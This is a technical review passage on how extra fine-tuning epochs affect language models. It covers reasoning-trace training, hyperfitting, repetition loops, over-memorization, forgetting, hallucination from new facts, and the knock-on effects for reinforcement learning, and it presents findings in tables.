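Kopiczko and colleagues found that token accuracy on the training data can show when repetition has stopped helping. Token accuracy is the share of answer tokens for which the model's most probable next token matches the demonstration. They measured it on 200 training examples. The table covers runs of 51,200 updates and gives test accuracy averaged over the three tests.

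| Epochs | Traces | Olmo3-7B: test accuracy | Olmo3-7B: token accuracy | Qwen3-8B: test accuracy | Qwen3-8B: token accuracy | Qwen3-4B: test accuracy | Qwen3-4B: token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 75.7% | 15.0% | 76.6% | 8.4% | 76.6% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 84.1% | 25.4% | 84.2% | 21.8% | 88.5% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 92.2% | 33.4% | 91.6% | 29.1% | 96.1% |
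| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 98.0% | 37.6% | 97.7% | 25.7% | 99.9% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 100.0% | 36.2% | 100.0% | 22.9% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 100.0% | 30.4% | 100.0% | 12.4% | 100.0% |

They suggest adding epochs until token accuracy is close to 100%, because gains level off there. This fits Olmo3-7B well, but the Qwen models did best at 96–98% and then got worse. Qwen3-4B lost more than half of its peak accuracy by 128 epochs. On these figures, a developer should stop just short of full memorization. However, the design cannot separate the effects of too much repetition and too few examples, since the 128-epoch models saw only 400 traces.

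Training token accuracy is easy to measure because it needs neither held-out examples nor generated answers. Its main limitation is that it cannot rise above 100%, and Qwen3-8B runs that reach 100% range from a small loss of test accuracy to a substantial one. The evidence also comes from comparing finished runs, so token accuracy might relate to test accuracy differently halfway through a long run, before the learning rate has decayed.

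The team leaves open why memorizing the training set should coincide with better answers to new problems, but tentatively suggests that repetition brings out abilities the model acquired in pretraining. One of its experiments fits this suggestion well. Olmo3-7B learned about as much from traces that ended in a wrong answer as from traces that ended in a right one, scoring 40.0% on AIME 2024 after 16 epochs on the wrong-answer traces and 37.3% after 16 epochs on the right-answer traces. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) adds a case in which the model had little ability left to bring out. It solved about 95% of the test problems both before and after training, whether it had seen 579 solutions about eight times each or 4,480 solutions once.

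The quality of the traces still matters. When the traces came from an 8-billion-parameter teacher, quadrupling the number of updates raised Olmo3-7B's best average score from 26.1% to 35.5%. With a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher, the best score fell from 21.6% to 20.8%. The choice of teacher should have made less difference if training only brought out abilities the model already had.

### Learning to finish

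Much of the gain from repetition came from answers that reached an end. Kopiczko and colleagues cut off each answer at 30,000 tokens. Averaged over the three tests, the single-epoch Olmo3-7B model finished 24% of its answers within that limit, while models trained for 32 epochs finished close to 89%. A separate GPQA evaluation counts finished and correct answers:

| Epochs | Answers that finished | Correct, among finished answers | Correct, among all answers |
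|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| 4 | 62% | 46% | 28% |
| 16 | 99% | 41% | 40% |

Accuracy tripled overall but stayed at about 41% among finished answers. Reasoning may still have improved, because the questions a single-epoch model finishes may be the easier ones. If so, a model that also finishes harder questions would have to reason better to keep the same accuracy. Comparing the models on the questions that both finished would help settle this.

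The single-epoch model had also seen many examples of how to stop. Each update used one complete trace, so every model in the comparison had trained on an end-of-answer marker 51,200 times. A more likely cause is that long answers give a model many chances to go wrong. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance at each token of entering a loop it cannot leave, it will get through a 10,000-token answer 37% of the time. Cutting the risk to 1 in 100,000 raises this to 90%, but by itself would lower validation loss by only about 0.0001 nats per token. Even slight sharpening of the model's predictions elsewhere in the trace would hide that improvement.

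Ren and colleagues saw a similar problem in the first few updates. Before fine-tuning, their 14-billion-parameter model wrote about 1,100 tokens per answer on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and solved 77.8%. After 20 updates, it wrote 22,700 tokens per answer and solved 68.2%. After eight epochs, it wrote 5,300 tokens and solved 95.3%. The pattern held across three random seeds. At an early checkpoint, the model had learned to write at length but often kept exploring unproductive paths. On coding and science questions, correct answers from later checkpoints contained more self-checking and less aimless exploration, so the model had apparently learned more than when to end an answer.

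### Cases where more training did not help

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* that fine-tuning made Qwen3-8B worse at predicting individual users' stances. They gave the model a new discussion and the past comments of a user of the forum Hacker News, and trained it to write the comment the user went on to post, followed by a label for the user's stance. Validation loss fell from 4.35 to 2.51 after one epoch, then rose to 2.67 by the third. The team trained three models and kept the checkpoint from each that best predicted stances on validation data. These checkpoints picked the right stance in 19.5% of test cases, compared with 27.8% for the untuned model under matching sampling settings. With about six stances to choose from, random guessing would score around 17%.

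This suggests that more training can do harm, but it doesn't support using validation loss to decide when to stop. Most of the fall in loss came in the first epoch, and two of the three selected checkpoints came from the end of that epoch. A developer who stopped at the loss minimum would therefore still have had a less accurate model than the untuned one. The third selected checkpoint came from epoch 3, so continuing had no consistent benefit either.

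Some of the errors concerned the form of the answer. The fine-tuned models more often chose the label "other", which was always wrong on this test set, and some reached the output limit before giving a label. The training objective probably contributed too, because the loss covered the whole comment as well as the short label. A model can greatly reduce that loss by learning how forum users write, without learning what a particular user thinks.

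In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a larger model's correct solutions to physics problems. The smaller model had to give its final answer as a Python function, which a grader ran on several inputs and compared with a reference. Signs of overtraining appeared at around update 100, but validation accuracy kept rising, from 44.6% to 58.4% by the end of the fifth epoch. Training for up to ten epochs gave equivalent results, so they used five.

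The rise to 58.4% agrees with the HotpotQA results, but the plateau limits how far those results can be extended. The run is weaker evidence about validation loss because the team plots accuracy against training loss and reports no held-out loss. The team also reports no scores for the ten-epoch runs, so accuracy could have risen or fallen slightly in them.

The learning rate may determine whether a plateau turns into a decline. When Ren and colleagues doubled their training to 16 epochs with the usual learning-rate decay, scores on most tests stayed stable or improved. With a constant rate, some scores outside mathematics fell late in training. When they also doubled that constant rate, even mathematical accuracy dropped, and answers grew longer again. This behavioural overfitting required both an aggressive learning rate and many epochs.

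### Many traces, one answer

A reasoning trace may run to thousands of tokens, but the test checks only the few that state the result. Many different traces lead to the same result, so a model can have a high loss on the demonstrated solution and still solve the problem every time. A model can also correct a mistake partway through a trace, for example by redoing a wrong arithmetic step, and reach the correct answer even though the detour may look nothing like the demonstration.

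Flaws matter more in a chat answer than in a reasoning trace because the user reads the whole answer, and no later step can cancel a clumsy paragraph or a false aside. The large gains from repeating reasoning traces in training are therefore weak evidence about how many epochs suit a chat assistant, particularly since chat answers are much shorter and a model has less trouble finishing them.

The stance study shows that scoring only the final answer does not make extra training safe. Its models also wrote a long comment followed by a short stance label, and only the label was scored. Different correct derivations lead to the same number, but different comments usually lead to different stances, so if the model writes a plausible comment by the wrong sort of user, a label that matches the comment will be wrong. Extra epochs should help most where many routes lead to one answer and the model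 can check its progress along the way.

Accuracy straight after fine-tuning can also mislead developers who plan to continue with reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports, from experiments on mathematical reasoning, that these scores are often biased towards simpler or repeated data. Loss on held-out reasoning examples and the chance of getting at least one correct answer in many attempts both predicted results after reinforcement learning better than accuracy did, improving rank correlation by up to 0.5. For a model that will go through reinforcement learning, a rise in validation loss may therefore be a useful warning even while accuracy is improving.

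## Experiments that overfit on purpose

In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models on a small set of texts until the training loss was close to zero, which they call hyperfitting. The models became far worse at predicting human text, but people much preferred the models' output after hyperfitting.

### The recipe

Hyperfitting needs no special training method:

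1. Take a pretrained model and 2,000 random passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long.
2. Train all the model's weights to predict the next token in these passages for 20 epochs. With batches of 8, this takes 5,000 updates. The learning rate is 0.000001, a tenth of LIMA's peak, to preserve what the model learned in pretraining.
3. Generate text with greedy decoding.

The passages contain no requests or answers, so the model learns to continue text rather than follow instructions. Validation loss never fell during this training, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would have meant keeping the original model.

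TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, wrote less repetitive text after only a few epochs. Carlsson and colleagues measured repetition by the type-token ratio, the number of different tokens in a text divided by its length. A 96-token text with 24 different tokens has a ratio of 25%. Human raters rarely liked texts with very low ratios, but a high ratio doesn't guarantee quality, since a list of random words would also score well.

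### What human raters preferred

For the human evaluation, the team took 300 passages from Wikipedia, fiction and BBC News. Each model received the first 32 tokens of a passage and generated the next 224. Freelance raters compared the model's continuation with the original, with the two shown in random order, and could call them equally good. Three people rated each pair. The table shows how often they judged the model's text at least as good as the original.

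| Model | Original model, greedy | Original model, sampled | Hyperfitted model, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 4.9% | 21.1% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek (7B) | 17.1% | 35.6% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 25.6% | 38.5% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 34.4% | not tested | 52.4% |

Under greedy decoding, hyperfitting raised every model's score by at least 17 points. The hyperfitted 8-billion-parameter Llama beat the original 70-billion-parameter one. The largest model scored 52.4%, but this does not prove that it matched the human writers. Ties count in the model's favour, so text that raters could not tell from human writing would score above 50%.

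The middle column gives a more realistic baseline, because greedy decoding is a poor way to get long texts from a pretrained model. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reported that always seeking the most probable text leads to bland writing and repetitive loops. It also proposed nucleus sampling (top-p), which picks at random from the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold. Carlsson and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.7 for their sampled baseline.

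For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, switching from greedy decoding to sampling gained 12.9 points without training, and hyperfitting added only another 4.4. That 4.4-point difference has a standard error of 2.3 to 4.0 points, depending on how closely the three ratings of each text agree, so it could be due to chance. Hyperfitting's advantage over sampling was clearer for DeepSeek and TinyLlama. But with continuations of 96 tokens instead of 224, the hyperfitted DeepSeek and 8-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the original models with sampling. For these two models, hyperfitting helps mainly with long texts, where loops have more time to develop.

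### Why sharpening does not stop loops

*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) explains why a model that has started to repeat itself often can't stop. Repeating a sentence tends to make another repetition more probable. Under greedy decoding, the model is stuck once the loop's next token is the most probable one at every position. Under nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, a position locks when the loop's token reaches a probability of 0.9, because the sampler then discards every alternative. If a temperature of 0.7 is applied first, a probability of 0.823 is enough.

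Sharpening therefore should not cure repetition. It makes a loop harder to leave under sampling and cannot change the text under greedy decoding.

However, hyperfitting does make predictions much sharper. On the 300 original passages, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's entropy fell from 3.47 to 1.46, and the average probability of its top-ranked token rose from 48% to 74%. Its perplexity rose from 13.1 to 103, a loss increase of 2.06 nats per token, which is about twice the rise in the 15-epoch Instruct-SkillMix run.

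One news passage shows how sharpening raises the loss. After "press coverage of Manchester", the original Llama gave "United" a probability of 42.3% and "City", the actual next word, 21.0%. The hyperfitted model gave them 92.8% and 2.0%. Both models rank "United" above "City", but the loss on "City" rises from 1.56 to 3.91 nats. Neither "Manchester" nor "United" appears in the fiction used for training, so the model had not memorised the phrase from that text.

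### Tests for recitation

A model that has almost memorised 2,000 passages might get high ratings by reciting them. Carlsson and colleagues therefore regenerated the texts with a filter that stopped the model from continuing any five-token sequence found in the training data. The ratings barely changed. TinyLlama's rating went from 34.3% to 35.0%, DeepSeek's from 45.2% to 44.1%, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama's from 42.9% to 41.2%.

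The team also looked for the longest sequence that each unfiltered text shared with the training set. Fewer than 2% of texts shared more than 10 consecutive tokens, although the longest matches were 37 tokens for Llama and 40 for DeepSeek.

Short matches became much more common when the prompt resembled the training data. The share of Llama's texts with a match of more than five tokens rose from 38% to 85% on fiction prompts but stayed at 4% on Wikipedia prompts. The fiction result is more relevant to instruction tuning because users often send an assistant requests similar to those in its training data. Matches of six or seven tokens may just be stock phrases, but developers should test for copying on familiar prompts as well as unfamiliar ones.

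### Same data, different preferences

The order of the training data also affected the result. Carlsson and colleagues hyperfitted Llama on the same passages with only two of them swapped, and again with all of them shuffled. Any two of the resulting models ranked a different token first at about 30% of positions in the original passages.

This suggests that part of the rise in validation loss comes from arbitrary preferences. In the earlier worked example, one training run might settle on token A and another on token B, and each model would have a high loss on text that uses the other token. However, the experiment does not show how many of the disagreements were between equally good tokens.

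The improvement also depended on the training data. In a separate comparison, hyperfitting raised Llama's average rating from 24% to 41% when the data was fiction, 51% when it was Wikipedia, or 66% when it was BBC News. The news-trained model did best even on fiction and Wikipedia prompts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from what a model learns from particular texts rather than from overfitting itself.

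Repetition did not always help, either. With updates fixed at 5,000, training TinyLlama on fewer than 2,000 passages initially lowered its type-token ratio. But the ratio stayed above 50% even with only 16 passages, each used 2,500 times. A run on 40,000 different passages, each used once, would take the same number of updates and show whether the model needs to memorise its data.

### Changes in token ranking

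Lowering the temperature can also make a model more certain, so *Beyond Temperature*, published in May 2026, tested whether hyperfitting merely does the same thing. It trained TinyLlama on 2,000 samples for 260 epochs, far longer than Carlsson and colleagues had. It then lowered the original model's temperature in each context until the entropy matched the hyperfitted model's, which took a temperature of about 0.59. The table compares 30 texts of 256 tokens from each version.

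| | Original | Original at matched entropy | Hyperfitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, in nats | 2.08 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Type-token ratio | 40.0% | 39.7% | 68.4% |
| Repeated two-token sequences | 59.2% | 60.4% | 14.0% |
| Same first choice as the original | 100% | 99.7% | 57.0% |

The matched-entropy control is less informative than it looks. Temperature doesn't change which token greedy decoding picks, so the middle column was bound to resemble the first, apart from small numerical effects. Carlsson and colleagues' sampled baseline is a better test of whether low temperature can replace hyperfitting, because temperature does affect sampled output.

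The changes in ranking are more informative. In an analysis of 256 generation steps, 61% of the tokens the hyperfitted model chose had also ranked first in the original model. Another 26% had ranked second to tenth, and 13% had ranked lower, a few of them below 200th. In three other small models, hyperfitting changed the top-ranked token at 37% to 46% of steps.

These changes do not seem to improve the model's next-word predictions. On held-out text, the share of tokens for which TinyLlama's first choice was wrong stayed fairly stable while its perplexity rose sharply. Many of the changes may simply replace one acceptable word with another. Carlsson and colleagues' hyperfitted models disagreed with each other about 30% of the time, nearly as often as hyperfitted models disagree with their originals. Only some of the changes need to be improvements, since one different word at the right moment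 can prevent a loop.

The researchers also ruled out a general preference for certain words. They took the 500 tokens that had risen most in rank and raised their scores in the original model by the average amount, scaled to various strengths. At half strength, repeated two-token sequences increased from 59% to 71%, and at 1% strength the increase was within the margin of error. The hyperfitted model must therefore promote different words in different contexts.

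### Changes in the final layer

To find where these changes arise, *Beyond Temperature* compares the internal activations of TinyLlama before and after hyperfitting. The early layers changed little. The distance between the two models' activations grew gradually to 22.0 by the second-to-last layer, then jumped to 81.6 in the last one. The activations in the last layer also spread over more directions, which the paper measures with the participation ratio:

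$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along the $i$-th of a set of independent directions. $D$ is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and 10 if it is spread equally over ten. Hyperfitting raised $D$ by about 81 in TinyLlama's last layer and by 18 to 36 in the last layers of the three other small models.

A training experiment gives some evidence that the last layer causes the improvement, which these measurements do not show. The researchers used LoRA to train only TinyLlama's last five layers, and repeated two-token sequences fell from 59% to 35%. Using LoRA on every layer reduced them to 33%, and full fine-tuning reduced them to 14%, so changes to the last five layers account for much of the effect but perhaps not all of it. The researchers did not test whether training only the early layers would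 work as well.

The results also vary between models, and near-zero training loss does not guarantee less repetition. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, full hyperfitting reduced repeated two-token sequences only from 66% to 65%, whereas LoRA on the last five layers reduced them to 21%.

### What remains of the sharpening explanation

Hyperfitting produces a large benefit under greedy decoding, so sharpening cannot fully explain the better text. Sharpening is still a good explanation for the rise in validation loss, as the "Manchester City" example shows. Training seems both to make the model overconfident, which raises the loss, and to change some of its top-ranked tokens, which improves the text.

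The temperature test suggested earlier for O'Neill and colleagues' models would also show how much of this rise is due to overconfidence, but *Beyond Temperature* adjusts temperature only for the original model.

Carlsson and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why the first choices improve. When a model gives the correct training token a probability of 0.3, up to two other tokens can rank above it, and they may be bad ones. Once the correct token has more than half of the probability, no other token can outrank it. Training to a very low loss may therefore teach the model to rank a suitable token first, and this may carry over to new text. The shuffling result is compatible with this hypothesis, since several different tokens can be suitable.

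### From continuing text to answering requests

Assistants have less to gain from hyperfitting because they already repeat themselves less. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (2024) found far fewer repetitions in an aligned model, meaning one tuned to behave as an assistant, even under greedy decoding. When Carlsson and colleagues hyperfitted the chat version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, its type-token ratio on long texts rose from 56% to 62%, compared with a rise from 35% to 63% for the pretrained version. The chat model was continuing passages without any instructions, and nobody rated its texts.

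Modern assistants still sometimes get stuck in loops. Chen and Wang found that, with default sampling and ordinary prose prompts, Qwen3-4B looped in none of its texts and Llama-3.1-8B in 7%. With prompts that called for structured output, they looped in 21% and 16%. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that reasoning models also loop under greedy decoding or at low temperatures. In one of its experiments, the loops disappeared after a small change to the training distribution, which meant that a model imitating it perfectly would never return to an option it had already tried. Repeated epochs may have similarly helped Kopiczko and colleagues' reasoning models finish their answers, by changing which option the models ranked first at points where a loop would otherwise begin.

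The hyperfitting results are most relevant to the early epochs of instruction tuning. Like the hyperfitted models, the SFT models behind InstructGPT and LIMA started as pretrained models, and an early checkpoint may still get stuck repeating text, a problem that further epochs remove. Once a checkpoint has stopped doing this, the results give little reason to expect that more training will improve its answers.

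Raters' preferences and type-token ratios are also weak evidence of whether a text is true. In one published sample, the hyperfitted Llama writes fluently that the states ratified the Twelfth Amendment to the US Constitution in 1805, a year too late. The original model gets the year right, though it makes other mistakes. A reader might well prefer the hyperfitted version, even though it would mislead a user who wanted the date.

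## What extra epochs cost beyond the training task

A model can keep its score on the training task while getting worse in ways the score does not measure. Researchers have found that long fine-tuning can make a model's answers less varied, damage its knowledge of facts, and leave less room for improvement from later reinforcement learning. A high learning rate does similar damage, and even a short run has side effects, so extra epochs are not always the cause.

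### Over-memorization

In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 examples from MetaMathQA, a collection of maths problems with worked solutions, and tested it on GSM8K. Between epochs 1 and 10, perplexity on the test solutions rose while accuracy stayed stable, a pattern they call over-memorization. In one run, perplexity had reached 16 by epoch 20, but the model still solved more than 70% of the problems.

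The pattern also appeared in open-ended answers. When the team trained the model on 10,000 general instructions, perplexity was lowest after epoch 1, at 2.9. By epoch 6 it had risen to 6.7, while the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval had climbed from 5.9% to its peak of 11.6%.

To look for hidden damage, the team compared the epoch 3 and epoch 10 checkpoints from a LoRA run on 100,000 MetaMathQA examples, which is not a small dataset. Test perplexity was about 4.5 times as high at epoch 10, an increase in loss of about 1.5 nats per token.

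| Measure | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K with a harmless sentence added to the prompt | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Average accuracy on six other benchmarks | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| Variety of wording (higher is more varied) | 47.7 | 37.7 |
| Variety of meaning (higher is more varied) | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| Calibration error | 0.145 | 0.204 |
| Success of an attack that identifies training examples (50% is guessing) | 58.5% | 72.2% |

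The later checkpoint scored 1.1 to 2.0 points lower on GSM8K with each of the four added sentences the team tried, such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together." These losses are small, since GSM8K has 1,319 test problems and each score therefore has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

Nearly half of the drop on the other benchmarks came from a single set of multiple-choice science and maths questions, where accuracy fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%, and both checkpoints must often have failed to give a usable answer. The later checkpoint may have become worse at following an unfamiliar format rather than worse at science and maths.

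The loss of variety is larger and more consistent. When Ruan and colleagues repeated this test with Mistral and Gemma models, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning, variety of meaning fell by 28% to 51%. This hurts developers who sample several answers. With three or more attempts per problem, the epoch-3 checkpoint was more likely than the later one to produce at least one correct answer. It also did better when a reward model picked the best attempt. Raising the later checkpoint's temperature to as high as 2 did not close that gap, as the coverage results of Chen and colleagues would suggest.

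To measure calibration error, the team grouped answers by the model's average token probability and compared that probability with the share of correct answers in each group. The later checkpoint was more overconfident, and most of its answers had an average token probability above 0.9. This measure is rough because a model can assign high probability to an answer's wording without assigning equally high probability to its result.

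The last row covers a privacy attack that uses the model's loss on each example to try to tell 500 training examples from 500 unseen ones. When it wrongly flags 5% of the unseen examples, it correctly identifies 12.0% of the training examples at epoch 3 and 22.4% at epoch 10. The attack exploits loss overfitting, so it works better as the gap between training loss and held-out loss widens. A developer with confidential demonstrations therefore has reason to watch that gap even if the answers stay good.

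### How much of this comes from repetition

The learning rate in that comparison was 0.0002. That was the best value for 5,000 examples in the same team's learning-rate sweep, but the best value for 100,000 was ten times lower. At the lower rate, test perplexity was still fairly low after ten epochs. The table therefore measures the damage from seven more epochs only at an aggressive rate, not at a well-chosen one.

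Another experiment suggests that repetition alone isn't the cause. Ruan and colleagues reduced the pressure on the model to become certain by multiplying each token's loss by one minus the probability the model already gave it, so a token at 99% counted for a hundredth of its usual weight. After ten epochs at the same high learning rate, the average on the six other benchmarks was 60.9%, slightly above the method's 60.2% at epoch 3. The chance of a correct answer in repeated attempts also improved, and perplexity at epoch 10 was less than half that of ordinary training. Since the model had seen the data as often as in ordinary training, the main problem is probably the pressure towards certainty.

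Performance outside the training domain can also fall before validation loss rises. In a separate comparison of checkpoints, LoRA's average on other benchmarks fell from 71.3% at epoch 1 to 70.6% at epoch 2 and 67.9% at epoch 9. Validation perplexity was lowest at epoch 2, so stopping there would have avoided most of the decline. With PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, perplexity was also lowest at epoch 2, but the average had already fallen from 68.0% to 65.5% and was still 65.5% at epoch 10, so stopping at epoch 2 would not have reduced the decline.

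### Other subjects

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of epoch counts on a 1-billion-parameter model they had pretrained themselves. They fine-tuned it on 100,000 solved maths problems for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 epochs, each in a separate run with a complete learning-rate decay. This dataset is 100 times the size of LIMA's, so one epoch involves far more training than it would on a small dataset.

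Maths scores rose until about the eighth epoch and then levelled off. Average scores on code, logic, tables and commonsense questions peaked after two to four epochs and then declined. A developer who tested only maths would therefore choose a model whose average scores on the other tasks had already fallen.

However, Qi and colleagues also trained for a single epoch on 50,000 to 400,000 different maths examples. Maths scores kept improving, while scores on the other subjects fluctuated and sometimes fell. Four epochs on 100,000 examples involve as many updates as one epoch on 400,000, so some of the decline probably comes from the amount of maths training rather than from repetition. The models were also weak. After one epoch on 100,000 examples, the model solved only about 13% of the maths problems. A stronger model might have more ability in other subjects to lose, or might retain it better.

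### New facts and old ones

Demonstrations often contain facts that the pretrained model cannot recall, and learning them can make it less accurate on facts it can. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer under several prompts. During fine-tuning, the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it learned the unknown facts, it made more false statements about facts it had previously recalled correctly. Stopping after 5 to 10 epochs instead of 50 reduced the harm because the model had not yet learned most of the unknown facts. Removing those facts from the training data or changing their answers to "I don't know" also helped.

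Early stopping classically works by keeping a model from fitting noise in the training data. Here it works for a different reason, since the new facts may all be true.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) added a control to separate the effect of new facts from that of repetition. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts it had known before training. Accuracy on these reached 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model was learning the question-and-answer format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When the team trained on known facts only, accuracy stayed stable over the same epochs and ended at 96%. Extra epochs were therefore harmful because they gave the model time to learn the new facts, not because they repeated the data.

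After learning that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Limited capacity doesn't explain this, because when Kaplan and colleagues replaced the invented names with random identifiers, the model forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts. New facts seem to interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

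The effect was smaller with ordinary instructions. When the team fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, its accuracy on held-out facts fell from 82.0% before training to 79.5% at the end, 7.4 points below the highest value in any of their Alpaca runs. The rate at which an LLM judge preferred the model's responses rose from 38.8% before training to 50.5% at epoch 4, so a developer tracking only that rate would not have noticed the factual decline.

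Training only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, kept accuracy on held-out facts at 86.0%, but the judge's preference rate reached only 47.2%. In the controlled experiment, this method had left nearly all of the new facts unlearned. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports a remedy that sacrifices less, which is to add a small number of known facts late in training. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites further controlled studies that found the same harm beyond short questions about single facts, in long-form answers and instruction data.

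### Damage from the learning rate

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fixed training at two epochs and varied the learning rate and batch size. Two of their 7-billion-parameter Qwen models scored within about 1 point of each other on a tool-use task, but the one trained with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 9.3 points higher on a set of general tests. In the runs that harmed the model's earlier abilities, scores on those abilities fell early in training, and the team concludes that fewer epochs would not have prevented the decline.

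Most of the general decline came on tests where the model has to write something, such as code, maths solutions or answers to IFEval's instructions. Multiple-choice scores fell much less. The model may therefore have kept much of its knowledge but become worse at producing a valid answer. A developer who checks for side effects only with multiple-choice questions could miss most of them.

A low learning rate limits improvement on the training task. On US bar exam questions, the configuration with the best balance of gains and losses raised accuracy by 23.3 points but lowered scores on the general tests by 9.9 points. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a general loss of at most 2 points, the best gain was only 7.3 points. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) likewise found that simply lowering the rate reduced forgetting but led to worse performance on the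 new task.

Loss on the new task gives little warning of forgetting. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) compared 1-billion-parameter models at the same SFT training loss and found that those trained at higher learning rates scored worse on general tests. They held the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, so differences in decay cannot explain the result. Joshi and colleagues found that runs with severe forgetting did not differ noticeably from other runs in new-task loss or in how far the weights had moved.

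Some loss of general ability comes with any fine-tuning. Every model that Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned lost some, whatever the learning rate. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared fine-tuned models with the original models and found that general abilities fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points. Measuring the effect of extra epochs therefore requires a comparison with a shorter run at the same learning rate, not with the original model. In one such comparison, O'Neill and colleagues' Qwen3-8B lost more than half of its IFEval score between two and eight epochs.

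The number of epochs means little without the learning rate, because many epochs at a low rate can cause less forgetting than a few at a high rate. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that at low rates, the number of updates needed to reach a given loss is inversely proportional to the rate. On a small dataset, a developer can make more updates only by repeating examples, so dividing the rate by four would turn a two-epoch run into an eight-epoch one that reaches the same loss, probably with less forgetting.

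### Less to gain from reinforcement learning

Many developers follow SFT with reinforcement learning, and extra epochs can make that stage less effective. Qi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved models less when they had trained for many epochs. The improvement also shrank as the number of different examples increased, so repetition was again only part of the cause.

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* studied the problem with more than a million GPU-hours of training and testing. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train models on maths solutions, then applied GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of answers to each question and rewards the correct ones. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model kept improving for up to four epochs of SFT, but more than two epochs did not improve its score after GRPO. SFT raised a 4-billion-parameter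 Qwen model's score before GRPO but lowered its score afterwards. In one comparison, a Llama model trained on more varied data without repetition began GRPO about 5 points behind one trained on repeated data and finished about 6 points ahead. Some of the repeated runs in that set of comparisons also used a higher learning rate, so repetition may not account for the whole difference.

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* found that two epochs on half the data beat one epoch on all of it in most of its experiments, both before and after reinforcement learning, and it does not recommend avoiding repetition altogether.

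Besides validation loss, the paper's other predictor of the final score is Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 answers to a problem is correct. If the model has written $n$ answers and $c$ of them are correct, the estimate for $k$ attempts is

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that a random selection of $k$ answers contains no correct one. If 4 of 256 answers to a problem are correct, accuracy on a single attempt is 1.6%, but Pass@64 is about 69%. GRPO can learn from such a problem only because the group sometimes contains a correct answer to reinforce.

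The table shows how well each measurement predicted the average score on seven maths benchmarks after reinforcement learning. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in final scores that a straight-line prediction explained, measured on models not used to fit the line.

| Measurement after SFT | Llama, rank correlation | Llama, $R^2$ | Mistral, rank correlation | Mistral, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
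| Accuracy on a single attempt | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Validation loss | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

The strongest evidence for continuing to monitor validation loss is that it predicted the final result about as well as Pass@64, which requires generating at least 64 answers to every problem. This link makes sense if both measurements reflect how much probability the model still gives to solutions other than its most likely one. Sharpening the model's distribution leaves reinforcement learning with fewer of these alternatives to explore.

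The evidence is limited to 16 Llama models and 10 Mistral models, and with only 10, the difference between correlations of 0.78 and 0.90 could be chance. The models also differed in both the number of training examples and the number of epochs. More varied examples would tend to lower validation loss and might separately improve reinforcement learning, so the correlation does not prove that the loss minimum is the best place to stop on a fixed dataset. Pass@64 can be used to compare models trained on different datasets, but validation loss cannot, because each model's loss partly depends on how closely the validation examples resemble its training data.

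Smaller studies also suggest that the last SFT checkpoint is often a poor starting point for reinforcement learning (RL). *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) started RL from the epoch 1 to 5 checkpoints of a model that navigates computer screens. The epoch-1 checkpoint began with lower rewards but learned faster and finished with the highest rewards.

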